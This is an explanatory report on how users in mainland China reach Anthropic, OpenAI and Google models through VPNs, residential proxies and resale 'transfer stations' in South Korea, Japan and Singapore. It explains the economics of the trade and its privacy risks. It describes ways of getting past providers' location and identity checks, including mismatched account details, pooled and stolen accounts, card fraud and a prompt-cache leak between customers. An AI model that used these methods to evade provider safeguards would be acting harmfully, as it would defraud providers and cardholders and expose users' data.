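# How Chinese users reach US AI models through South Korea, Japan and other third countries

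## Which countries may use US frontier models, and how providers judge location

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each publish a list of the countries where people may use their AI models, and none of the lists includes mainland China. Many people and companies there still use the models through servers, accounts and subsidiaries in listed places such as South Korea, Japan and Singapore. This practice, called routed access here, mainly involves frontier models, the most capable ones available at a given time. Its scale is uncertain because neither the providers nor outside researchers have published a figure for how much of South Korea's or Japan's use comes from China. Much of what people believe about routed access is therefore inferred, and some of it is rumour.

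Most of the restrictions are in public documents. All three companies restrict access by the user's location. Anthropic also restricts it by who owns the customer, and this distinction matters a great deal when a Chinese company opens an office in Seoul or Singapore.

### What a provider can see

People can use a model through a website or app, such as ChatGPT or Claude.ai, or through an API, which lets software send requests to the model. Companies use APIs to build models into their own products. Providers bill API use by the token, a unit of text a few characters long. An AI agent that reads a whole codebase, runs the tests and tries again uses far more tokens than a person asking a model questions, so heavy users are usually programmers.

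Each request arrives with an IP address, a number that identifies the user's connection and is used to route the reply. Providers determine the country by IP geolocation, looking up the address in a database that matches blocks of addresses to places. The firms that compile these databases use records from the registries that assign addresses, reports from network operators, and their own measurements. They usually get the country right, but they get it wrong when someone sells or leases a block of addresses abroad and the database has not yet been updated. Roaming can also mislead providers about a user's location, because phones abroad commonly send their data through their home operator. A visitor from Shanghai who opens an app in Seoul may well show up with a Chinese address.

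The larger problem is that geolocation only shows where a connection appears to start, which may not be where the user is. A VPN routes a user's traffic through a server elsewhere, and a proxy is a relay that forwards requests on a user's behalf. In both cases the provider sees the relay's IP address, which maps to the exit country (where the relay is), regardless of the user's location.

Colab is a Google service that lets people write code in a browser and run it on a remote machine. According to a note on Google's page of available regions, Google goes by the region of that machine, not the user's. The note was still in the copy of the page that Tech Dev Notes (2026) dated 26 June 2026.

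The same logic can block people who have broken no rule. In *Cannot access Google's Gemini API from a Cloudflare Worker*, a post on Google's cloud forum, developers in Melbourne describe calling Gemini from a program running on Cloudflare, which has servers in many countries. Australia is on Google's list of supported countries, but they received the error "User location is not supported for the API use." Google had probably checked the location of the Cloudflare server that forwarded the request, which may have been outside Australia.

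OpenAI appears to judge location by more than a user's current IP address. In *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories*, it acknowledges that users can still get an unsupported-country error after returning home from an unsupported country. Its troubleshooting advice concerns data stored in the browser, so some record of the trip evidently stays on the device. OpenAI also blocks customers who use a payment method from an unsupported country.

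### The supported-country lists

The three companies agree on the six places that matter most to this subject. In the spring and early summer of 2026, Anthropic's *Where can I access Claude?*, OpenAI's *Supported countries and territories* and Google's *Available regions for Google AI Studio and Gemini API* all listed South Korea, Japan, Singapore and Taiwan, and all omitted mainland China and Hong Kong.

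The companies list the countries they support. OpenAI explains in a help article, *OpenAI API - Supported Countries and Territories*, that it publishes no separate list of excluded countries and that any place missing from the list is unsupported. The lists differ on countries other than China. OpenAI supports Afghanistan, Myanmar and Yemen, which Anthropic does not. Google's list includes Venezuela, which the other two omit, and the uninhabited Heard Island and McDonald Islands. The lists therefore reflect, at least in part, each company's own choices rather than a single government blacklist.

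Google's list covers only the Gemini API and AI Studio, the company's workbench for developers. The same page directs people in other countries to the Gemini API on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform for businesses, so Google may still sell Gemini in another form in places that aren't on the list.

Providers enforce these lists through contracts. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, which API customers accept, include the list of supported regions and apply it to both the customer and the customer's own users. A South Korean company that builds an app on Claude therefore breaks the terms if it serves people in Shanghai. Customers must also cooperate with reasonable requests to verify their identity, and they may not resell access without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can suspend the service if it reasonably believes that a customer or one of the customer's users is breaking these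 rules. Individual subscribers instead accept Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), which forbid them to share an account or resell access. OpenAI likewise reserves the right to block anyone who uses or offers its services outside its supported countries. In all these cases, the penalty is normally the loss of an account.

### From location to ownership

Anthropic has never opened Claude to mainland China. *Claude封号简史* (袁, 2026), a short history of Claude account bans, recounts that Claude.ai launched in July 2023 in the United States and Britain only. Anthropic later added many other countries, but not the mainland. Some recent product changes seem aimed at mainland users, although the mainland is still not on the list. Claude now has menus in simplified and traditional Chinese, and its payment page has offered UnionPay, the Chinese card network, and let users choose China as their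 billing region. The menus are weak evidence because people in Singapore and Malaysia also read simplified Chinese, but the billing region is harder to explain.

OpenAI did not support China either, but for a long time many API requests from Chinese addresses got through. In late June 2024 it emailed developers whose traffic came from unsupported regions and told them that it would take further measures to block that traffic from 9 July. The rule stayed the same, but OpenAI now meant to enforce it against software as well as against people using its website. Alibaba, Baidu and the Beijing start-up Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) offered free tokens or help with migration to developers who switched to their models. In *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025), carried by Free Malaysia Today, the news agency AFP linked the absence of OpenAI's products to the growth of Chinese ones.

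A block on Chinese addresses does not stop a Chinese company from sending requests through a subsidiary in Singapore, where the address is genuine. Anthropic changed its rules to cover such subsidiaries on 4 September 2025. *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (Anthropic, 2025) bars companies whose ownership subjects them to control from an unsupported jurisdiction, "regardless of where they operate". The ban includes any business in which companies based in unsupported regions hold a stake of more than 50%, whether directly or through other firms.

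Suppose a Beijing company owns all of a Hong Kong holding company, which owns 60% of a software firm in Singapore. The software firm may not use Claude, even though it is in a supported country and even if all its staff are Singaporean. The word "includes" makes majority ownership one example of control rather than its definition. This matters when a Beijing parent owns 70% of a holding company that owns 70% of the Singapore firm. The parent's indirect stake is only 49%, but it controls the firm through a majority stake at each step, so the general wording about control would seem to cover the firm. Anthropic's announcement does not set out how to calculate indirect stakes, and the method could determine whether a company with complicated ownership may use Claude.

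Anthropic gave several reasons. Chinese law can compel a company to share data or cooperate with the intelligence services, regardless of where it operates or what its staff prefer. Subsidiaries could use Claude to build applications that end up serving the Chinese military. They could also use it to advance their own AI through distillation (training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, one) and then compete with companies from the United States and its allies.

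The argument from legal compulsion supports the rule well, because ownership is the right test if the concern is what a government can force a parent company to do. The distillation argument supports it less well. Distillation depends on what a customer does with the outputs, and Anthropic's terms forbid customers everywhere from training competing models on them. Here the ownership rule is more of a precaution, for cases where Anthropic doubts it would catch the breach. The last reason also plainly reflects Anthropic's commercial interest, which the company does little to hide.

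Anthropic's ban on companies majority-owned by Chinese entities was an industry first, according to AFP in RTÉ's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities*. The Financial Times, as relayed by The Decoder, reported that the ban could affect companies including ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba. An unnamed executive told the Financial Times that it could reduce Anthropic's revenue by the "low hundreds of millions of dollars" and that rivals might win some of the business, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Bars Companies Majority-Owned by Chinese Entities from Buying its AI Services*. This was one insider's estimate, made before anyone could know how many of these customers would leave.

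A newer version of the policy took effect on 12 November 2026. Anthropic had announced it on 8 October, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026). As reported in Sputnik's *美国公司禁止俄中等国公司使用Claude* (2026), it bars every organisation registered or headquartered outside the supported countries, including its staff wherever they work. Russian media took this for a new ban. Kommersant's *Anthropic ужесточила правила доступа к Claude для компаний из России* (2026) reported a tightening that covers Claude.ai, the API and models reached through cloud platforms, while Meduza's *Russian media outlets are reporting a ‘new’ Claude AI ban* (2026) pointed out that the rule dated from the year before. Meduza's account is more accurate, because the core of the policy is the 2025 ownership rule and the new text mostly makes that rule clearer.

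Anthropic now requires customers to pass tests of both location and ownership, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026). A Korean engineer on a business trip to Shanghai fails the location test, and a Chinese company's subsidiary in Seoul fails the ownership test. A Chinese citizen who lives in Tokyo and works for a Japanese company would seem to pass both, since neither test is based on nationality.

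OpenAI's and Google's country lists have no ownership test, so under those lists alone, a Chinese-owned company in Tokyo counts as a customer in Japan. OpenAI has recently focused on intermediaries instead. EconoTimes reported that from 20 November 2026, a third-party service needs OpenAI's approval before it can give its users direct access to the models.

### The Great Firewall is a separate barrier

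A user in mainland China faces another obstacle before any provider's rules apply. The Great Firewall, the Chinese government's system for filtering traffic between the mainland and the rest of the internet, blocks ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. It interferes with the look-ups that turn a site's name into an address, and it drops or resets connections to blocked sites. China has its own reasons for blocking these services. Since August 2023, its regulations have required companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public to follow the state's content rules, and many of them must also pass a security assessment and register.

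The firewall blocks requests leaving China, and the provider's location check rejects those that arrive. Hong Kong shows that these barriers are separate. The city lies outside Beijing's internet controls, as Fortune (2026) noted, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic offers its models there, so someone in Hong Kong can reach the provider's servers and still be refused. Users in Shanghai would be in the same position if Beijing took the firewall down. They would still need a way past the firewall if Anthropic added China to its list of supported countries.

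People confuse China's firewall with US companies' country restrictions because a VPN affects both. It carries traffic past the firewall and gives that traffic a foreign exit country. Unauthorised VPN use is a matter for the Chinese authorities, while breaking the supported-country rules is a matter between the user and an American company. A reader commenting on ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology and policy, made the same distinction between the firewall and the companies' restrictions, and objected that the companies punish a whole population for the conduct of its government.

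### Why people go to the trouble

China has capable models that work without a VPN, and many are free to download. The simplest explanation for why people there still reach US models through other countries is that many Chinese programmers think those models write better code. Academics and engineers at several technology companies told WIRED during a 2026 reporting trip to China that they preferred Claude to Chinese models for generating code and were eager to try each new release (the University of Georgia reposted the article as *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic's Geolocation Restrictions*). When Anthropic released Fable 5 in early June, many users immediately posted their first impressions on Chinese social media. Anthropic withdrew the model worldwide a few days later because of new US export controls.

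Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, who has studied the resale of Western AI access to Chinese users, told WIRED that Chinese models are six to nine months behind and that in coding "you can obviously tell the gap". Fortune's comparison from the same month suggests a shorter lag. It rated V4, the newest model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, about equal to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT 5.4, which had come out in February and March. Both estimates could be right, because a model can match others on general tests and still be noticeably worse at long programming jobs.

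None of this evidence comes from a survey. WIRED spoke to people who were willing to talk to an American magazine, and a researcher who studies the market for Claude access will mostly meet people who want Claude. But other reporting also suggests that there is demand for Claude in China. ChinaTalk describes Anthropic as the company with the most rigorous geographic blocking and its models as very popular with Chinese developers, which suggests that these developers will go to considerable trouble to use them. Osawa reported in *Anthropic’s ID Verification Imperils Chinese Founders* that large technology companies and start-ups had also been getting around the restrictions, and that Anthropic had "quietly flourished in China" as a result, at least until it began to ask some customers for identity documents.

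National rivalry seems to deter few Chinese users from using US models. Matt Sheehan, who researches Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told WIRED that policymakers and engineers in China are much less bothered by American ideas and products than Americans are by Chinese ones.

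## How a user in China appears to be in South Korea, Japan or Singapore

The simplest form of routed access is a VPN. For example, a programmer in Shanghai who wants to ask an American model a question on its website might run a VPN app that connects to a rented server in a Tokyo data centre.

### One request by way of Tokyo

The browser encrypts the question with HTTPS, as it does for any secure website, and only the model provider can decrypt it. The VPN app then adds a second layer of encryption, which only the Tokyo server can remove, and addresses the result to that server.

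The request first crosses the programmer's home broadband line and the Great Firewall. The broadband company knows whose line it is. Both the company and the firewall's operators can see that an address in Shanghai is exchanging data with one in Tokyo, as well as the timing and amount of data. They normally can't see the question or which website it is going to, but if the laptop looks up the website's name outside the VPN, the lookup reveals the website. The firewall's operators can also recognise the traffic patterns of many VPNs, and may block a connection without knowing which website it was for.

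In Tokyo, the server removes the outer layer of encryption, replaces the programmer's address with its own, and records which customer the connection belongs to so that it can return the answer. The VPN operator therefore knows the Shanghai address. It usually knows the website too, because browsers normally send the site's name unencrypted when they open a secure connection. It can't read the question or tell which Claude or ChatGPT account is asking, because the inner layer is still encrypted. However, a VPN app that installs its own security certificate on the laptop could read everything. The company that owns the data centre can see traffic arrive from Shanghai and leave for the provider, and could try to match the two by their timing.

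The carriers that take the request across the Pacific see only the Tokyo address and the provider's. The provider, or a company it pays to receive its web traffic, then removes the inner layer and can read the question and identify the account. It also sees the Tokyo address as the source of the request. The browser may also send details, such as its time zone, that don't fit a user in Japan.

The provider encrypts its answer and sends it to the server in Tokyo, which looks up its record, adds the outer layer again and forwards the answer to Shanghai.

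| Who | Shanghai address | Which provider | Question and answer | Account with the provider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home broadband company and firewall operators | Yes | Normally no | No | No |
| VPN operator | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Carriers across the Pacific | No | Yes | No | No |
| Model provider | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

No one in the table has a "yes" in every column. The provider knows what the programmer asked, while the VPN operator knows only that the connection came from Shanghai. To link the two, an investigator would need records from both companies with accurate times, because many VPN customers may share one Tokyo IP address. A transfer station, a commercial relay that sells access through its own accounts, is much worse for the user's privacy because its operator can read every question and answer.

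### Residential proxies

The address in this example belongs to a data centre, which a provider can easily find out. Public registries record which organisation holds each block of addresses, and commercial databases label many blocks as hosting. Few people browse the web from inside a data centre, so a personal subscription that always connects from one looks like somebody using a relay. A data-centre address is normal for API traffic, because companies run their software in data centres. When a developer asked on OpenAI's forum where some unexpected traffic was coming from, another user replied that API connections should come from data centres the developer knew about.

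A residential proxy relays traffic through a household's internet connection. The user connects to a proxy company, which passes the request to a device in, say, a flat in Osaka. That device contacts the model provider, which sees an address that a Japanese broadband company has assigned to a home. Some householders agree to this for money. Others don't know that strangers are using their connection, because they installed a free app without reading the terms or have malware on a cheap television box.

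The proxy company learns the user's address and the destination, much as a VPN operator does. The household's broadband company sees what looks like its own customer visiting the model's website. Neither company can read the user's question as long as the HTTPS encryption is intact. If the model's provider blocks the household's address, the people who live there may lose access too.

The share of Chinese use of US models that passes through household internet connections is unknown. ChinaTalk mentions proxy networks among the suppliers to the transfer-station trade, but gives no figure for household connections. Residential proxies matter here mainly because they make IP addresses less reliable evidence of location, so a provider can't take a home IP address in Osaka as proof that the user is there.

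### Why the exit is often nearby

Nearby countries have an advantage because distance adds delay. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres a millisecond, so every 100 kilometres between the two ends adds at least one millisecond to a round trip.

The table below gives the minimum round trip between Shanghai and San Francisco. San Francisco stands in for the model's location, though the servers could be elsewhere in the United States. The distances come from AirMilesCalc's *All Flights from San Francisco (SFO)*, CityDistance's *Distance from Shanghai to Major Cities* and, for the leg between Singapore and San Francisco, Aero Corner's *Flight Time Estimator*.

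| Route | Distance one way | Minimum round trip | Added by the detour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 9,877 km | 98.8 ms | – |
| Through Seoul | 868 + 9,085 = 9,953 km | 99.5 ms | 0.8 ms |
| Through Tokyo | 1,760 + 8,286 = 10,046 km | 100.5 ms | 1.7 ms |
| Through Hong Kong | 1,229 + 11,128 = 12,357 km | 123.6 ms | 24.8 ms |
| Through Singapore | 3,809 + 13,582 = 17,391 km | 173.9 ms | 75.1 ms |

Routing through Seoul or Tokyo adds almost no delay because both cities lie close to the direct route. On a globe, the shortest path from Shanghai to San Francisco heads north-east, passing near Korea and northern Japan. The direct, Seoul and Tokyo routes are effectively tied in length, because some of these distances are measured between airports and others between cities, which can shift a total by a few tens of kilometres. Singapore lies in the wrong direction, so routing through it adds about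 75 milliseconds.

Real connections are slower than the theoretical minimum because cables don't follow the shortest path and equipment along the way adds delay. In June 2025, Microsoft measured median round trips from its West US region of 107 milliseconds to eastern Japan, 130 to central Korea and 171 to Southeast Asia, its region in Singapore. These times are roughly 25 to 45% above the minimum for the Pacific leg.

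The leg out of China is far less predictable. Madory (2025), in *CLM Chowder*, reported round-trip times from an Alibaba data centre in Shanghai. Trips to Google's data centres in North America generally took 200 to 250 milliseconds, more than double the minimum for the distance. Trips to Seoul took 82 milliseconds to Microsoft's cloud and 356 to Google's, although the minimum is under nine. Madory saw signs of congestion on the Chinese side at busy hours, and wondered in passing whether China deliberately leaves its international links short of capacity. Congested networks often give his type of test message the lowest priority, so ordinary traffic may do somewhat better.

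Adding Microsoft's 130 milliseconds for the Pacific crossing gives a total of about 212 milliseconds for a route through Seoul on one network and 486 on the other. These totals are rough because they combine measurements from different months. But the difference between two networks in the same city is several times the delay added by going through Singapore, so a good connection out of China probably matters more to a user than the choice of country.

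These delays make little difference to somebody waiting for a written answer. In tests described in Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1*, the model took at best 2.27 seconds to begin its answer and then, at the same setting, wrote about 55 tokens a second. An answer of 550 tokens would take a little over 12 seconds, of which the detour through Singapore would account for 0.6%. A new secure connection typically needs about three round trips before the answer starts to arrive, which increases the delay from the detour to a bit over a fifth of a second, but only at the start.

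The added delay matters even less with long prompts. Epoch AI found that GPT-6 Sol, with reasoning switched off, took about 1.3 seconds to produce its first token when given 50,000 tokens of input and 17.4 seconds when given 850,000. A programmer who gives a model a large codebase won't notice an extra 75 milliseconds. For an agent that makes 200 requests one after another, routing through Singapore would add about 15 seconds to a job that would last at least seven and a half minutes, based on the fastest time Fable 5.1 takes to start responding. Live voice conversation is more sensitive to delay, but most of the reporting on China describes other uses.

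Users can therefore choose a country for reasons other than latency, the first being whether the provider supports it. Hong Kong is about 50 milliseconds quicker than Singapore on the calculation above, but it is useless as an exit because none of the three providers supports it. Zilan Qian, who wrote ChinaTalk's study of transfer stations, mentions in its acknowledgements that she reaches Claude from mainland China through a VPN's Singapore server. She is only one user, but she evidently finds the longer route good enough.

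Another likely reason is that VPN companies need to rent servers, and Japan, South Korea and Singapore all have large commercial data centres. Singapore may also have an advantage in language and payment, because many people there speak Mandarin and Chinese companies often have offices and bank accounts there. These explanations are plausible, but they are inferred from what each country offers, not from evidence of how users choose.

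### An account has a country too

A VPN changes only the country that a connection appears to come from. A user can switch from a server in Tokyo to one in Singapore in seconds, but this doesn't change the account's records, such as the registered phone number, the billing address and the country of the bank that issued the card.

According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic asks for a phone number and an overseas credit card with a matching billing address. Chinese users of Western AI tools generally combine a VPN with a foreign phone number and an international payment method, according to a WIRED article reposted by the University of Georgia. Many still report on Chinese social media that Anthropic suspended their accounts without warning.

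In one reported case, a user in Beijing presented himself as a Japanese person working in Taiwan. Only the claim to be in Taiwan would make him eligible, since the country rules ignore nationality. The claim to be Japanese would be meant to make an account with details from more than one country look ordinary.

An account whose payment details and connection point to different countries would look ordinary because many legitimate customers have one. A Korean engineer on a two-year posting to Singapore may keep a Korean card and phone number, and an employee in Seoul may use a subscription that the head office in Tokyo pays for. A provider that refused every account with a mismatch would lose many of these customers. Matching details don't prove a user's location either, since a user in Shanghai who has a Japanese card and connects through a server in Tokyo has a consistent record.

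### Routing by accident

Sometimes a request goes through another country without anyone intending to disguise where it came from. With edge hosting, companies such as Cloudflare make websites faster by keeping copies of a customer's program in data centres around the world and running it near each user. If the program calls a US model, the call leaves from whichever data centre is running it, and the model provider may mistake that data centre's country for the user's.

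In mid-2024, OpenAI began to warn customers about traffic from unsupported regions. One developer, who had several projects with separate API keys, asked on OpenAI's forum how to find the key responsible, in a thread titled *Identifying API Keys with Traffic from Unsupported Regions*. OpenAI didn't show customers the IP addresses their requests came from, so the developer guessed that an app on Cloudflare was the cause and restricted it to users in supported regions. Customer support later said that some of the app's traffic, likely about 5%, had come from mainland China, Hong Kong and Macau before 2 June 2024. Even then, the developer didn't know whether the restriction had solved the problem.

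That 5% is one of the few figures available on this subject, but it's a poor guide to wider use. It covers one app, combines Hong Kong with the mainland, and comes from a customer's account of a support conversation. It may be too low even for that app. OpenAI could count only the requests it recognised as coming from those places, and if Cloudflare had run the program in Tokyo for a user in Shanghai, the request would probably have looked Japanese. Such a user needs no VPN if the firewall doesn't block the app, and may not know that it uses an American model.

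Even the developer can find it hard to tell accident from intent. The operator of a chatbot described the same warning in *Unsupport API Traffic Issues (OpenAI has detected traffic from unsupported regions)*. The operator had already blocked some countries and suspected that users were getting in through proxies, while other developers blamed Cloudflare's choice of data centre. Either explanation could be right, and the operator had little chance of finding out without some check on where visitors were. The operator refused to add a service that does this, considering it an intrusion on visitors' privacy.

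The hosting company Vercel warned in *OpenAI will not support the Hong Kong region (hkg1) for Functions* that OpenAI's block of July 2024 would cover programs running in Vercel's Hong Kong data centre, and suggested that customers exclude that location. This helps developers whose legitimate users were being turned away. The app would also work again for users in Hong Kong, because their requests would now leave from somewhere else, although OpenAI's rules still forbid offering it there.

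The same mechanism also shuts out people in supported countries. In *How to exclude specific data centers (colos) from Worker routing*, a developer called adilson described a paying customer in South Korea whose requests Google's Gemini refused because Cloudflare had handled them in Hong Kong. During an earlier free trial, Cloudflare had served the same customer from Tokyo and everything had worked. Another participant explained that the user's internet provider determines which Cloudflare data centre receives the traffic, so neither the customer nor the developer had chosen Hong Kong. *Location Constraints when Calling OpenAI API from Cloudflare Workers* describes the same pattern with OpenAI's models, where a call from Tokyo succeeded and one from Hong Kong failed.

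Geolocation services can place a server in the wrong country. In June 2025, OpenAI began refusing requests from programs in Google's Seoul data centre. Ashuro reported in *OpenAI API 403 Error from GCP asia-northeast3 Region* that geolocation services placed one of the addresses in Hong Kong. A mistaken database entry seems enough to explain that refusal, but OpenAI also refused requests from another developer in the thread, whose address a look-up correctly placed in Seoul. OpenAI later told customers that it had fixed the problem.

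## How transfer stations resell access to many users

The programmer in Shanghai can get a connection out of China with a VPN or a residential proxy, but still needs a personal account with the provider. A transfer station (中转站) removes that need by selling the use of accounts it already holds.

### One request through a station

The customer pays the station in yuan, usually through WeChat or Alipay, and receives a key, a long string of characters that software sends with every request so that the service's operator knows which customer to charge. Anthropic and OpenAI issue keys to their own API customers, but this one comes from the station and works only there. The customer then sets a coding tool to send its requests to the station's server instead of the provider's.

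*The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026), a paper on the security of API intermediaries, describes what such a server does next. It checks the customer's key, picks one of the provider accounts in its pool, attaches that account's key and forwards the request. It then passes the provider's answer back as it arrives and records the number of tokens used. A transfer station deducts those tokens from the customer's balance.

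The server is outside China, but the customer can reach it without a VPN because the Great Firewall doesn't block every little-known server abroad that forwards requests to the providers.

The provider sees the station's server and the pooled account. It can read each question but has no phone number, card or address for the person who asked it. If a station puts 40 customers on one account, they look to the provider like a single, very busy customer. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes such a case, discovered through a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox. The account behind the application was a reseller's relay with more than a dozen unrelated customers, who had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. One of those customers had spent about an hour on the grant application.

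Encryption also protects the customer much less than with a VPN, because the customer's software encrypts the question for the station, which decrypts it and encrypts it again for the provider.

| | VPN | Transfer station |
|---|---|---|
| Account with the provider | The user's own | The station's |
| Payment | To the provider, with a card it accepts | To the station, in yuan |
| What the operator can read | Which site the user visits | Every question and answer |
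| What the provider knows about the user | Account details and content | Content only |
| After a ban | The user has to find a new account | The station switches to another account |

### Free software, shared accounts

Setting up a station takes little original programming. Unit 42, the threat research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that many stations run on a few open-source programs such as one-api and new-api. These programs manage customers' keys and balances and choose an account for each request. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud*, points out that both are legitimate products. A company in Seoul might install new-api to share its own OpenAI account among departments, so a server running it isn't necessarily a transfer station.

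Sharing accounts creates a privacy problem between customers, even when the operator is honest, because of prompt caching. When a long prompt begins with text that the same account sent recently, the provider reuses its earlier processing and reports how many tokens it reused. *KeyPooling* (Sun, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether one customer of a relay could use that number to learn about another.

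One customer, Alice, sends a long random text. Another, Bob, sends the same text, Alice repeats it, and Bob then sends a different one. If the provider reports reused tokens for only the second and third requests, Bob has detected that somebody sent Alice's text before him. Sun and colleagues got this result with all five of the open-source gateways they tested, for both OpenAI and Anthropic, whenever the customers shared an account. None of the five gave each customer a separate account by default. The researchers also found the problem outside the grey market, at OpenRouter, a large and legitimate American aggregator, where they could read across accounts for 12 of the 28 model labels they tested.

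On one live service, they also recovered part of a planted text that the attacker had never seen. That part held 16 bits of information, about as much as two typed characters, so the demonstration was a long way from reading a stranger's code. The attack also needs a long, exact match and works only while the text is in the cache. For most customers of a station, its operator is a bigger risk than this attack.

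### Who supplies whom

The fullest public account of the trade is *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (Qian, 2026), a ChinaTalk investigation from May based on desk research and informal conversations. It describes a chain of small businesses, most of which never deal with each other directly.

The supply chain starts with account suppliers, who register accounts in bulk or buy them. They depend on other sellers for phone numbers, payment cards and, increasingly, ways to pass identity checks. Station operators run the servers, collect payment, spread requests across their accounts and replace accounts that the provider shuts down. Some of their customers are resellers, who buy access wholesale and sell it in small amounts on Taobao, China's big online marketplace. The rest use the models themselves, including students, professors, individual programmers, and firms that build the API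 into their own products. There may also be a market for logs of the requests and responses, because a record of real programmers working with Claude is good training material for another model.

According to Qian, almost nobody runs the whole chain, which makes it hard to shut down. If a provider closes down one operator, the suppliers and customers remain, and a new operator can reconnect them within hours. 안 (2026), in *[안광섭 AI 진테제] 중국의 토큰 그레이마켓...미국AI 정가 10%에 판매*, a column for ZDNet Korea, mentions specialists who replace accounts within 24 hours of a ban.

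Customers may also not know whom they are buying from. If someone buys from a reseller on Taobao, there are at least two businesses between them and Anthropic, the reseller and the transfer station, and more if the station gets its access from another station. Every server along the way that decrypts the customer's request can read it.

Much of the recent interest in the trade comes from The Information's *How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market*, published in October 2026. It opens in an office building in Haidian, Beijing's university and technology district, where, according to one occupant, six of roughly 30 tenants sell Chinese customers access to Claude and other US models. IANS's *Underground market for Anthropic’s Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage* (2026), which summarises a South Korean newspaper's summary of the report, states the count as fact without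 mentioning the occupant.

The reports also differ on the national figure. 안 relays an estimate of thousands to tens of thousands of resellers, while IANS gives only tens of thousands. Neither explains how the estimate was made. Finding six sellers in one building does suggest that the trade is fairly open, but Haidian is among the likeliest places in China to find them, so that count is a poor basis for a national estimate.

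Some resellers operate on a larger scale than pooled personal accounts would allow. According to IANS, they get enterprise contracts from Anthropic or Amazon's cloud business by signing through shell companies, which they set up in the United States, the Middle East and Southeast Asia. These contracts are difficult to trace because they are between companies outside China.

The stations violate US providers' ban on unapproved resale and, as Qian notes, China's registration rules for AI services. The Chinese authorities mostly leave small stations alone, but the risk of enforcement grows with the size of the business.

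### What one yuan buys

Transfer stations usually charge one yuan for usage that costs one dollar at the provider's official API rates, according to Qian. With the dollar worth just under seven yuan, the customer pays about 15 cents, a discount of roughly 85%. Headlines tend to put the price at 10% of the official rate, but that would mean charging about 0.7 yuan for the same usage.

Some offers are far cheaper. Matt Lenhard's investigation, the one that Willison summarised, quotes a package from one operator's price-comparison site that offered $3,333 of Anthropic usage for 425 yuan. That is 0.13 yuan per dollar of usage, or about two cents, a discount of 98%. (*An inside look at the relay market powering token resellers and fraud* gives the ratio as $0.13, apparently because it mixes up the two currencies.)

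However, these prices are in the station's own units. Unit 42 found advertisements in which the seller issues its own credits, which customers have no independent way to check. A station that frequently switches accounts also loses the benefit of caching, so the customer pays full price for text that the provider would otherwise have processed almost for free. Qian suspects that some stations also inflate the token count on purpose. If a job uses twice as many tokens as it would through the official API, a discount of 86% shrinks to 71%.

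### How a station can charge so little

The providers' own pricing is part of the explanation. Anthropic's Claude Max subscription costs $200 a month, with limits on use but no charge per token. A heavy user gets far more use from it than $200 would buy through the API. A station can divide one subscription among many customers and give each an hourly quota.

Reselling a subscription can be profitable, at least on paper. At seven yuan to the dollar, a $200 monthly subscription costs the station 1,400 yuan. If the station charges one yuan per dollar of usage, it has to sell $1,400 of usage, or seven times the subscription's price, to break even. Subscribers informally estimate that a fully used subscription provides usage worth 10 to 20 times its price. At 20 times, the station would take in 4,000 yuan a month.

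That margin depends on how long the account lasts. If sales were spread evenly over the month, they would cover the subscription after 11 days at the higher estimate and 21 days at the lower one. A station that loses its accounts within a week loses money on them, unless it got them for less than the official price.

Qian argues that stations can reach 10% or 5% of the official price only by also selling their customers' data. But a subscription that yields tokens worth 10 to 20 times its price already supplies them at 5 to 10% of the official rate, before the station's other costs, so stations may not need to sell data to reach those prices. That yield can't explain a price of 2%. It is unknown how many stations rely on subscriptions, but they are the most believable source of cheap supply because the gap between subscription prices and the official rate is real and exploiting it requires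 no theft.

Stations also use free credits. Anthropic has given new API customers $5 to try the service, and Qian lists bulk registration for these credits among the stations' methods. At the usual price, a station earns only five yuan (about 70 cents) from each $5 credit, which has to cover the phone number and everything else the account needs. Credits for start-ups are worth much more. *Inside the underground market for AI access*, by the login software company Okta, says that Anthropic offers up to $100,000 and Google up to $350,000, and that one reseller of unlimited tokens attributes its low prices to these credits. That is the seller's own explanation, and Okta doesn't tie the seller to China. Okta also reports that another Claude reseller accidentally exposed part of its system, which revealed nearly 900 active users.

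Fraud can bring a station's cost of access close to zero. Willison's examples are paying with stolen cards, having a bank reverse the payment after using the service, and sending questions through companies' support chatbots that will pass anything on to a model. Anthropic reports that the proxy services behind distillation campaigns open thousands of accounts with false identities and fake or stolen cards, and use API keys stolen from legitimate customers. Anthropic is well placed to detect this fraud because it can see failed payments and customer complaints. But it doesn't say how much of the services' access comes from fraud, and it was describing networks it had caught serving AI labs, which may use more fraud than a station serving a few hundred programmers.

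The victims' bills can be large. Okta's *Signing in without actually signing in* mentions nearly $1 million at one organisation and $600,000 in credits at another, where a single key was stolen. Nothing connects these cases to transfer stations, but they show how much usage a thief could sell. Qian found it difficult to verify what share of the supply is stolen.

### What the operator can do with the traffic

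A transfer station profits in three ways, which the trade calls "three meals from one fish" (一鱼三吃). It earns a margin on access, saves money by supplying a cheaper model than the customer ordered, and sells the stored logs of questions and answers.

The logs of a coding agent are especially valuable because they contain source code, the steps the model took, and signs of which answers worked. Several Chinese developers have said publicly that operators sell access only to attract customers and make their real profit from the logs. In May, Qian considered it unverified that operators were systematically collecting and selling logs. Collections of Claude's outputs were circulating openly on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, but their origin was unknown.

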